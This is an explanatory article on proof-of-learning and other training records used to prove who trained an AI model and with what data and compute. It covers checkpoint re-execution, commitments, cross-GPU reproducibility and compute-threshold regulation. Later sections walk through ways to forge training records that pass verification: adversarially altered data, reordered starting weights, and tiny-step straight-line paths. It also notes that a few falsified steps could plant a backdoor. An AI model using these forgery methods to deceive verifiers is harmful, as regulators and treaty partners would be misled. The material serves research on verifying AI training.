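# Proof-of-learning and training records as evidence of who trained an AI model

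## What a training record has to prove

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. The numbers determine what the model does, but you can't tell from them alone which company produced them, what data went into them or which computers did the calculating. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a developer who had trained a model had no way to prove that the numbers came from that training. Researchers have since proposed several kinds of evidence, including detailed logs, signed statements, reports from the chips and mathematical proofs. The term training record covers all of these, even the most informal log. The party that offers a record, such as a company or a contractor, is the prover. The party that checks it, such as a court, a regulator or a foreign government, is the verifier.

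### Weights, steps and checkpoints

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. To produce an output, the model combines its input with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and training is the search for weights that make the outputs good. Most training uses some variant of stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeats one operation, the training step, a great many times. In each step the program draws a small batch of examples from the training data, measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones (the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

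Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

Here Wₜ is all the weights after step t, and L is the average loss on that step's batch. The gradient ∇L lists one slope for each weight, and the learning rate η is a small number that scales how far the weights move. Each set of weights therefore depends on the previous set, the batch and the settings.

A training run small enough to do by hand shows the consequence. The model has a single weight w and outputs wx for an input x. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is ½(wx − y)², half the squared gap between the output and the right answer y. The slope of the loss with respect to w is (wx − y) · x. The two training examples are (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 3).

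If the run takes (1, 2) first, the model outputs 0, the slope is (0 − 2) · 1 = −2, and the weight moves to 0 − 0.1 · (−2) = 0.2. On (2, 3) the model then outputs 0.4, the slope is (0.4 − 3) · 2 = −5.2, and the weight ends at 0.72. If the run takes (2, 3) first, the slope is −6 and the weight moves to 0.6; on (1, 2) the slope is then −1.4, and the weight ends at 0.74. Only the order differs between the two runs. Further passes do not remove the difference. If the run keeps cycling through the examples in a fixed order, the weight at the end of each pass settles near 1.565 when (1, 2) comes first and near 1.609 when (2, 3) does. The weight with the lowest total loss is 1.6, between the two.

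The order of the data affects the result, but the result alone doesn't reveal what data produced it. Someone who sees only the number 0.72 can easily invent a history for it, since one step from 0 on the made-up example (x = 1, y = 7.2) also gives exactly 0.72. A record therefore needs more than a plausible path to the final weights, and much depends on fixing the data before anyone has a reason to invent some.

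In practice a program chooses the order by shuffling. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the random seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The seed therefore fixes both the starting weights and the shuffle, and would determine whether the toy run gives 0.72 or 0.74. A second run with the same seed on graphics chips usually gives a result close to the first but not identical, because the chips round their results and the order of additions varies with how the hardware schedules its work.

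Developers also save copies of all the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They do this routinely so that a run that crashes can resume from the last checkpoint, but the files are large. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one copy of a 405-billion-weight model at about 810 gigabytes. A training transcript is the full record needed to repeat the run: the data and their order, the code, the settings, the seeds and the saved checkpoints. A verifier with the transcript can repeat some of the logged steps and check whether they lead to the logged checkpoints. This is called re-execution, and it is the core of the proof-of-learning protocol that Jia and colleagues proposed.

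### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A transcript is only a collection of files, and its owner can edit files. Three cryptographic tools limit that freedom.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing the last decimal place of one weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

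*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme in which a developer lists the versions of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the settings and seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times, then signs the list and binds it to the hash of the model file. A customer who downloads the model can confirm that the list concerns exactly that file, but the signature doesn't show that the list is true. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a working system for small models, makes a false list harder to produce by having the training platform generate the signed list while it runs the engineer's job. The verifier then has to trust whoever runs the platform. This is an improvement, but a small one if the engineer and the platform share an interest in lying.

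A commitment is a published hash that fixes a record at a given date without revealing it. The prover posts the hash somewhere public and hard to alter, and keeps the record private. The prover can later show the record to a verifier, who hashes it and compares the result with the posted hash. If the record is short enough to guess, anyone can hash the candidates until one matches, which would take about a hundred guesses for the toy result. Provers therefore add a long random string to the record before they hash it.

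A Merkle tree lets a prover reveal one batch of a large training record without handing over the rest. The prover hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four items, proving that item 3 belongs to the tree takes the item itself, the hash of item 4 and the combined hash of items 1 and 2. The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks it against the published one. The proof needs about twenty hashes for a million items and about thirty for a billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a protocol in which the trainer publishes one short hash before the run begins, built from a private description of the training procedure and the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. After that, the trainer cannot swap in an invented example such as (1, 7.2) without breaking the commitment.

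### Five claims that people run together

"We trained this model, and here is the record" sounds like one assertion. It contains at least five:

1. Someone did the work, meaning that they spent roughly the computation that such a run requires.
2. This procedure, applied to these data, gave these weights.
3. The record existed by a certain date.
4. The run took place on these machines.
5. This party carried out the run, or someone else carried it out on this party's behalf.

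Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a student hands in a notebook page with the toy run on it, ending at 0.72. She may have done different sums and copied the answer from a neighbour. She may have done the sums correctly yesterday but dated the page last year. She may have used a calculator that the rules forbade. Or everything on the page may be right, but she may have written it for a classmate who paid her.

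Researchers already make some of these distinctions. Jia and colleagues require evidence that the prover expended the computation and, separately, that the prover computed the steps correctly. Their definition of dishonest forgery covers only forgers who get past the verifier with less computation than honest training takes. It excludes a well-funded adversary who uses as much computation as the real trainer to make up a false history. That exclusion matters little when a thief wants a shortcut, but a great deal when a state wants to hide something. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also lists verifying training data, verifying what chips computed and proof of learning as separate unsolved problems.

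The date is probably the easiest claim to establish and to overinterpret. A published hash shows that the record is at least as old as the publication, but not that anything in the record is true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a trainer who produces all the commitments alone could fabricate a consistent set for computations that never happened, so they want an outside device to observe the traffic between the machines.

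Proving identity depends most on evidence outside the record. A signature points to a key, and a certificate, company register, contract or other evidence has to connect that key to a person or firm. Even then, the signature may identify only the operator, which ran the training job. The sponsor, which paid for the run, directed it and received the model, can be a different party, and the update formula does not depend on who pays. The following sections test the evidence for each of the five claims.

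### Who offers the record, and why

A record's strength as evidence depends on who keeps it and what they stand to gain. Both differ sharply across three situations.

In an ownership dispute, two parties claim the same model, and one of them may have stolen the weights or received a leaked copy. Jia and colleagues assume a strong thief, who knows the weights, the model's design, the settings and the full training dataset, and lacks only the randomness of the original run, such as the seeds and the order of the batches. The true owner can produce intermediate checkpoints that the thief never saw. But the thief can train the stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps truthfully, and claim that the run began from a lucky set of starting weights. A training record therefore has to account for the starting weights as well as the steps that followed.

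A developer that has to show a regulator or a treaty partner that it kept to the rules has reason to understate its training, whereas a thief exaggerates by claiming somebody else's work. The developer might leave out a dataset, a later round of training, or an entire second run on other machines. Even a perfect record of one run cannot rule out another, unrecorded run, so checking compliance also involves looking for undeclared computation. For arms control precedents, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which rely on declarations and inspections, and to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any verification regime. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, and they make verification a key part of it because the parties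 would not trust each other.

In both of these situations the record-keeper wants others to believe the record, and will usually accept some expense and inconvenience to make it convincing. But when someone disowns or disguises a model or a run and an investigator has to find out who is behind it, the record-keeper may want to mislead the investigator, or may keep no records. The evidence then has to come from parties with no stake in the secret, such as chip makers, cloud companies and banks, or from the weights themselves. The same problem already arises with hardware. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

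### Why the question matters in 2026

Several laws now regulate AI models according to how much computation went into them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (in effect, single additions or multiplications). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Nobody can determine this total from the weights alone, because different amounts of training can produce the same weights. In the toy run, two steps on real examples and one step on an invented example both give 0.72.

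Regulators therefore depend on self-reporting by developers, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who write that no technical method exists to check a trainer's claims about data, procedure or compute. This claim is more accurate for the largest runs, which are the ones the thresholds apply to, than for small ones, for which protocols have existed since 2021.

Proposals in the United States would rely more on the same unchecked numbers. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. It would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, promised in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan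 AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that under the bill Americans' safety would never depend on "a company's promise". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also calls for legislation, including auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

A limit on inputs is of little use unless someone can count them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or mid-2028 if Congress acted at once. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that even a deployable proof of concept for their method was about 36 months away, or around mid-2029.

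## Keeping a record and re-running part of it

The proof-of-learning protocol that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 lets a trainer keep a record that others can check, without new cryptography. It needs only ordinary hardware and ordinary training code with extra logging. Most of the difficulty is in comparing re-run training steps with the log, because two honest runs of the same steps seldom give exactly the same numbers.

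### What the trainer logs

One full pass through the training data is an epoch. A run of E epochs with S steps in each takes T = E · S steps. At every step the trainer logs which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, the model's design, the loss and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Every k steps the trainer also logs the weights. For the toy run of the previous section, with k = 1, the log would contain the weights 0, 0.2 and 0.72, the order of the two examples, a hash of each example, and the learning rate of 0.1.

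The hashes matter most when the trainer wants to keep the data private. In what Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the trainer publishes only the hashes and hands over a batch when the verifier asks for it. The hashes stop a dishonest trainer from inventing data at that point to fit a made-up sequence of weights.

When the run ends, the trainer encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it. The trainer then signs the encrypted file with a private key and publishes the file, or just its signature, with a timestamp, for instance on a public ledger. Encryption stops a rival from reading the log and reusing its contents, but a rival could still copy the whole encrypted file and sign the copy with a different key. The verifier would find a valid log in both files and would use the timestamps to decide in favour of whoever published first.

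The signature shows only that someone with the key signed the record. That could be the company named on the record, an engineer who left with the key, or a front company. The signer may not have done the training either, because a trainer can give a finished log to someone else before anyone has published anything.

### Where the run started

The verifier first checks the starting weights, because a thief could claim that stolen weights were a lucky random start. The protocol requires that the trainer either drew these weights at random or took them from an earlier model that has its own proof.

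Programs draw random starting weights from a standard distribution, usually bell-shaped or uniform, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The verifier compares the logged weights with the claimed distribution by means of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, the test takes the share of the weights that lie below x and the share that the distribution predicts, and measures the largest gap between the two:

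D = maxₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|

D and the number of weights n give a p-value, the probability that genuinely random weights would show a gap at least this large. Jia and colleagues test each layer separately and reject the record if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, 0.01 in their experiments. On average, seven training steps were enough to make ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, fail the test, and one step was enough for the larger ResNet-50. At that point, both networks still classified images hardly better than chance.

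With twenty honestly drawn layers, the chance that at least one falls below the 0.01 cut-off is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so a verifier has to set a stricter cut-off for deep networks. The test also cannot show whether the trainer drew the weights once or picked the most convenient of a thousand draws.

If the run began from somebody else's model, the trainer must attach that model's proof-of-learning, which may itself rest on an earlier one. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The chance that an honest record passes is the product of the chances for each proof in the chain. If each check accepts honest work 99% of the time, a chain of five passes about 95% of the time and a chain of twenty about 82%. Jia and colleagues count this as a limitation.

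Missing earlier proofs are a more immediate obstacle. In *OPEN-1B*, a report from the decentralised-computing company Gensyn, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that the developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek publish the weights but only partly disclose their data and methods. A company that adapts one of these models therefore has no earlier proof to attach to its own record. The verifier must either reject an honest record or accept the borrowed weights as a fixed starting point and check only the training that came after. The second choice is probably the sensible one, but the record then doesn't establish the origin of the borrowed model.

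### Repeating a segment

A segment is the stretch of k steps between two saved checkpoints. To check one, the verifier loads the logged weights at its start, compares the logged batches with their hashes, performs the k steps, and measures how far the result lies from the next logged checkpoint. This distance is the reproduction error. The verifier accepts the segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged checkpoint, and δ is a threshold that the verifier sets beforehand. Suppose a trainer alters the toy log to show 0.5 in place of 0.2. Repeating the first step gives 0.2, which is 0.3 away from the logged value. Repeating the second step from 0.5 gives 0.9, which is 0.18 away from the logged 0.72. One false checkpoint spoils both of the segments that touch it.

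An exact match would make the threshold unnecessary, but computers round. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the second addition rounds to 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics chip (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Jia and colleagues describe the effect as a small random term zₜ at every step:

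Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

They prove that, under this model, the uncertainty about the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths for the run grows exponentially. Each small gap also changes the next gradient. In the toy run this does no harm because the loss is a simple bowl. A step on (1, 2) shrinks any gap in the weight to 0.9 of its size, and a step on (2, 3) shrinks it to 0.6. But the loss of a neural network curves downwards in some directions, and gaps widen in those directions.

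Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated run ended from the original by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Each run took 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. They reported the error relative to the distance between two models that had the same design and data but different random starts and batch orders. An error of 1 means that the repeated run ended as far from the original as a separately trained model would.

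Repeating the whole CIFAR-10 run with the same starting weights, batch order and settings gave an error of about 0.96, while repeating single steps from their logged starting points gave an error of about 0.001. A verifier therefore learns almost nothing from repeating a run from beginning to end, but can check it well in short pieces. Repeating the training between checkpoints saved once per epoch, which many developers keep anyway, still gave errors well below 1.

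The software's deterministic mode, which restricts the choice of algorithms, was a poor substitute. It reduced the error for the complete CIFAR-10 run to about 0.57 but did not produce a similar reduction for ResNet-50. It also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

The threshold has to lie above the largest error that honest work produces and below the distance between unrelated models. With an interval of k = 1, these limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and with k = 78,000 they are almost equal. A short interval allows a tight threshold but takes more storage. The right threshold also depends on the chips, the model, the data and the learning rate, so one calibrated on one run doesn't carry over to the next.

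This calibration is impractical for a very large model because it requires two complete, independent training runs, and nobody will spend another hundred million dollars to measure the distance between two unrelated models. Jia and colleagues suggest a cheaper rule of thumb, setting the threshold at the average size of a few weight updates. The verifier then has to judge from a few short tests how much noise to expect from honest training, and a forger can exploit any extra noise the verifier allows, as the attacks in the next section show.

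### What the log costs to store

The saved weights make up nearly all of the log. With |W| for the size of one checkpoint, they take up

(E · S / k) × |W|

The CIFAR experiments produce 200 checkpoints with one saved per epoch, or 78,000 with one saved per step. Jia and colleagues halve the storage needed by saving 32-bit weights in 16-bit form, which adds very little error.

Language models train on most of their data only once, so the number of epochs is close to 1 and the storage needed depends on the length of the run. If the model with 405 billion weights trains for 100,000 steps and the trainer saves the weights every 100 steps, the log holds 1,000 checkpoints of 810 gigabytes each, or about 810 terabytes.

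That figure leaves out the values the optimizer stores. Plain gradient descent needs only the current weights, but Adam, a common optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, which are needed to repeat a training step. Donaghy and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and the two averages in 32 bits each, so a checkpoint takes ten bytes per weight instead of two. For a model with 405 billion weights, that is about 4 terabytes per checkpoint, or about 4 petabytes for a thousand checkpoints.

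Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose saving the weights at every step but keeping only the last 100 copies. Those copies take up about 81 terabytes, which the researchers consider small compared with the storage a cluster of this size already has. A verifier can then challenge recent steps immediately. For older steps, the trainer needs either the full archive or a way to regenerate the missing weights exactly.

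### How many segments to check

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier re-runs only part of it. Jia and colleagues check the few segments of each epoch in which the weights changed most. This is meant to catch a forger who attaches the end of a stolen model's training history to a low-compute run from a random start, which leaves one very large jump in the log. In their test, the jump was about as large as the distance between unrelated models. Checking the largest step of each epoch would find it, whereas 200 steps picked at random from the 78,000 would have only a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

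The weakness of this rule is that the forger can know it too. Random choice gives the forger nothing to plan around, and its strength is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction f of all segments is false and the verifier draws q segments at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^q

If f = 5% of the segments are forged and the verifier draws q = 59 at random, the chance of missing every forged segment is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the verifier catches the forgery about 95% of the time. For the same confidence, the verifier needs 299 draws at f = 1% and nearly 3,000 at f = 0.1%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so 59 draws work as well for a million segments as for a thousand.

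The cost of the check depends on how often the trainer saved the weights. In the example with 1,000 checkpoints, 59 segments contain 5,900 steps, about 6% of the training. If the run cost $100 million, the computing for the check costs around $6 million. Saving the weights ten times as often would cut that to $0.6 million and raise the storage for the weights alone from 810 terabytes to 8 petabytes. The verifier also needs a cluster that can hold the model, and borrowing the trainer's cluster requires some of the trust in the trainer that the check was meant to make unnecessary.

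The formula assumes that the trainer can't foresee which segments the verifier will check. The trainer must therefore commit to the whole log before anyone learns the selection. Otherwise it could do those segments properly and invent the rest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a safeguard against the verifier. Before training starts, the verifier publishes a commitment to a random seed. Once the trainer's log is frozen, the verifier reveals the seed, and a fixed rule turns it into the positions to check. The commitment hides the positions from the trainer until then and stops the verifier from changing them to spare or target anyone. A missing checkpoint must count as a failure, because a trainer could otherwise claim to have lost the false ones.

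Sampling detects large falsifications much more reliably than small ones. If a trainer skipped half of the work, five draws will expose the gap about 97% of the time. But a trainer who added a hidden behaviour to the model may have falsified only a handful of steps. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection to proof-of-learning, noting that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a response the model gives only to a secret trigger. If one segment in 1,000 is false, 59 draws will find it about 6% of the time.

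Each check also reveals training data to the verifier. If the verifier checks Q segments per epoch, Jia and colleagues calculate that it will see an expected 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset. In their experimental setting, with one segment of 12 steps checked per epoch, this is 99.8%, because the model trains on every example 200 times and each is likely to appear in at least one checked batch. If a language model reads its data only once, checking 6% of the steps reveals about 6% of the text.

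### Making different chips agree

If a verifier could reproduce the trainer's numbers exactly, it would not need the threshold, and the trainer could store hashes in place of most of the weights. Jia and colleagues considered hashing the weights but rejected it because honest results that differ only by rounding would have different hashes.

Fixing the seed and switching on deterministic mode can make a training run repeatable on one type of chip, but this usually fails when the verifier has a different type. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained ResNet-50 on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The three models scored 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% on the same test.

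The trainer can prevent differences between chips from affecting the re-run by calculating with more digits than the model needs. It computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output to 32 bits before passing it on. Results from different chips differ only in the last digits, so rounding normally removes the difference. It can fail to do so when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if outputs were rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's chip might give 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the auditor's chip gives 2.5001, which rounds to 3. The two runs would then drift apart. To prevent this, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down and gets 2.

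Copying every rounding direction would create new errors. If the trainer's chip gives 3.0001, the trainer rounds down to 3. The auditor's chip may give 2.9999, and rounding that down would give 2. So the trainer logs a direction only for values near the halfway point and marks the rest "ignore".

With this log, every pairing of the three chips produced identical weights, both in training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and in fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights). For GPT-2, the compressed log took about 20 megabytes per step. Saving the weights at every step would have taken 2.78 gigabytes by the paper's count, more than 140 times as much. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged directions per step, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

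The method's developers tested it on single GPUs and left training across many chips to later work. A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round each borderline value, so n such values allow up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. The developers argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, since all of those models still come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave the question open. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object that disagreements between chips are not guaranteed to stay in the far digits. They also consider extra precision a bad fit for modern training, which has moved to fewer digits to save memory and time.

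### Searching for the first wrong step

Exact replay makes disputes much easier to settle. Srivastava and colleagues adapted a procedure from a blockchain protocol, and they call it optimistic because everyone accepts the trainer's result unless someone objects. An auditor who objects repeats the training and saves a hash of the weights at the same intervals as the trainer. Both parties build a Merkle tree over their hashes and compare the roots. If the roots differ, they compare the two halves of the tree, then the halves of the earliest half that differs, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten of these comparisons to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. They agree on the checkpoint just before it, so one of them must have computed the steps in between wrongly, and a judge can find out who by repeating only those steps.

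Arun and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extend the search to individual operations, such as a single matrix multiplication. Once the parties have found the first disputed step, they compare hashes of every operation within it and find the first one that took the same inputs but gave different outputs. The judge recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

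The parties can find the disputed step without saving a checkpoint for every step. Each of them saves N checkpoints over the whole run, finds the interval in which the disagreement began, repeats that interval while saving N more, and continues until a single step is left. As a fraction of the original training, the extra work is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …, which adds up to 1/(N − 1). This is a little over 5% with N = 20 and about 1% with N = 100. For the model with 405 billion weights, 20 checkpoints take about 16 terabytes before optimizer state, compared with 810 terabytes for a thousand.

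All of this takes the judge little computation, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run to have anything to compare. That may be acceptable for a client who fine-tunes a small model with two competing suppliers, the kind of customer both papers are aimed at. It is impractical as a routine check on a $100 million run. The guarantee also holds only if at least one supplier is honest. If every supplier cheats, the procedure still picks a winner, and the client gets an incorrectly trained model.

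When training can be replayed exactly, the verifier can still re-run only randomly chosen segments, but compare hashes instead of distances. This leaves no threshold to calibrate and no tolerance for a forger to exploit.

### Training that repeats exactly

Exact replay used to have serious drawbacks, and much of the work of 2025 and 2026 has gone into reducing them. Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that adds the terms of each sum in the same order on every chip. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum, and only the order within that sum affects the rounding, so RepOps can still calculate different entries in parallel. The 2025 version ran on one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit precision, so Arun and colleagues' complaint about precision applied in part to RepOps too.

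Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps and used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. They had to control more than the order of additions. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's by default do not. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different hardware. The researchers chose one convention for each of these and made every chip follow it, often giving up an ability that the better chips had. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of GPUs, so that one machine can replay the training done on 48 GPUs.

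The trainer's software computed a hash of the full training state at each of the 80,957 steps, and the trainer published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor can repeat a step and compare the hash. A single H100 would need more than three and a half years to repeat the whole run, so the trainer wants many volunteers to certify different steps. Together they can cover every step, which answers the backdoor objection in a way that sampling can't, but it is unclear how many will take part. The trainer describes RepOps as proprietary, so volunteers have to trust the trainer's own library to do the arithmetic correctly. A flaw in the library would be reproduced exactly on every machine, so the hashes would still match.

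Training took more than five times as long as with the standard software, not counting the hashing, which added about 6 seconds to each step. OPEN-1B was therefore trained on only 400 billion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), a tenth as many as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes sums reproducible with less computation by using very coarse numbers. In its 4-bit format, each number is one of 15 small values times a scale that it shares with its neighbours. The products of such numbers are whole multiples of some small unit, and a 32-bit floating-point number can hold whole multiples exactly up to 2²⁴. If the absolute values of all the products in a sum add up to less than that, no addition is rounded, so the order of the additions doesn't affect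 the result. CertiSum checks this condition in advance with a quick upper bound, keeps the chip's fast result where the bound is low enough, and recomputes the sum exactly where it isn't. In tests on a language model with 8 billion weights, sums in 99.2% of cases needed no more than the available 24 bits. Training with CertiSum on AMD and NVIDIA chips gave the same weights bit for bit, although the test covered only 200 steps.

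These methods differ widely in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Work | Where results match exactly | Tested on | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | ResNet-50; GPT-2 fine-tuning | 20–40% for the trainer |
| Arun and colleagues | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one per run | Llama with 1 billion weights | 67% on an A100, 374% on an older T4 |
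| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | OPEN-1B, complete pretraining | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long in total |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same kind of cluster | Llama with 7 billion weights, 8 H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs |

The low figure in the fourth row comes with a weaker guarantee, which covers only chips of the same type. The figure also leaves out tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing the work in which several chips in a server each hold part of a matrix and add up their partial results. The existing deterministic settings for that addition reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a purpose-built routine could avoid most of the loss, but they have not yet built one.

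Still, some of the largest developers now use repeatable training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software behind DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. Determinism helps developers find hardware faults and programming errors, which can silently corrupt a run and come to light only weeks later. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to debug production training. A developer that already trains deterministically to find bugs can offer the same determinism to a verifier at little extra cost.

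The verifier may still lack the chips the trainer used. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce on an ordinary processor, bit for bit, what the matrix units of a particular NVIDIA GPU compute, without requiring changes to the trainer's software. A verifier could then check a step without owning the GPU, although an ordinary processor is far slower than the chip it imitates.

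## Forged records and the tests that catch them

In 2021 Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a training record takes at least as much computation as training the model. They based this on experiments with the obvious shortcuts and had no proof. Running gradient descent backwards from the final weights took more computation than honest training, and appending the end of a stolen run to one that took little computation left the large jump described in the previous section. The claim was refuted within a few months.

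### Data made to fit the weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records by altering the training data. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The forger alters photographs in a similar way, so that a training step on them moves the weights in a chosen direction. The invented example (x = 1, y = 7.2), which moves the toy model's weight from 0 to 0.72 in one step, is a one-weight version of this forgery. The hashes in the log do not prevent it, because the forger hashes the altered photographs.

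In the simplest version, the forger trains honestly for a few steps from a random start and then alters one last batch so that the final step produces the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues described this attack but found it hard to make the search for the altered batch converge. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included all seven designers of the original protocol, could not make it converge.

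Fang and colleagues explain the failure with a counting argument. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update of ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 numbers that can take any value. Altering a photograph can therefore produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. The argument is weaker for a batch of 128 photographs, which contains about 393,000 numbers, and stronger for larger networks with many millions of weights.

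In the version that works, the forger also invents the checkpoints, placing them so close together that each lies within the verifier's threshold δ of the next. The altered batch then only has to leave the weights almost unchanged for the re-execution to end close enough to the next logged checkpoint to pass.

Zhang and colleagues also exploited the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the starting weights to keep the whole path short. The test ignores the order of the values, so a forger can rearrange random draws to start closer to the stolen weights. Suppose three stolen weights are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, and three honest random draws are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. In their original order, the draws lie about 1.7 from the stolen weights. Rearranged as 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, they lie about 0.17 away, and the test gives the same result.

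Fang and colleagues reproduced this second attack but showed that it depends on a loose threshold. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 steps between checkpoints and a threshold of 0.1, which lets the model differ by 10% after those steps. When Fang and colleagues divided both numbers by ten, the attack no longer converged. Constants that programs add for numerical stability keep the loss, and therefore the update, slightly above zero even on a perfectly learned example, so a tight enough threshold rejects the forgery. The verifier sets k and can choose a small value.

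The attack also takes considerable computation. Fang and colleagues measure it in forward passes, each of which runs one batch of data through the model. An honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so a segment of 100 steps takes about 300. Altering the data for one such segment takes at least 4,400, so the forger saves computation only by logging a much shorter run. A faster variant takes about 43 passes per round of alterations, which is less computation than honest training if six rounds are enough.

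### Steps smaller than the tolerance

Fang and colleagues showed that the earlier attacks depended on lenient settings, then devised one that doesn't. The forger draws a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights, places checkpoints along it much less than the tolerance δ apart, and logs a learning rate so close to zero that no batch could noticeably move the weights. A verifier who re-executes a segment therefore ends up almost exactly where the segment began, which is within δ of the next checkpoint. The attack needs no altered data, and the logged data can be random noise.

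Suppose the forger logs the ResNet-20 run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps, and the random start is as far from the stolen weights as two separately trained models are from each other. The line from the start to the stolen weights then has 7,800 gaps, each about 0.00013 of that distance. The threshold in the experiments was 0.008, about sixty times as large, and the forged records passed even though the verifier checked every update. Each forged segment takes about as much computation as one forward pass, while ten honest training steps take about 30 forward passes' worth.

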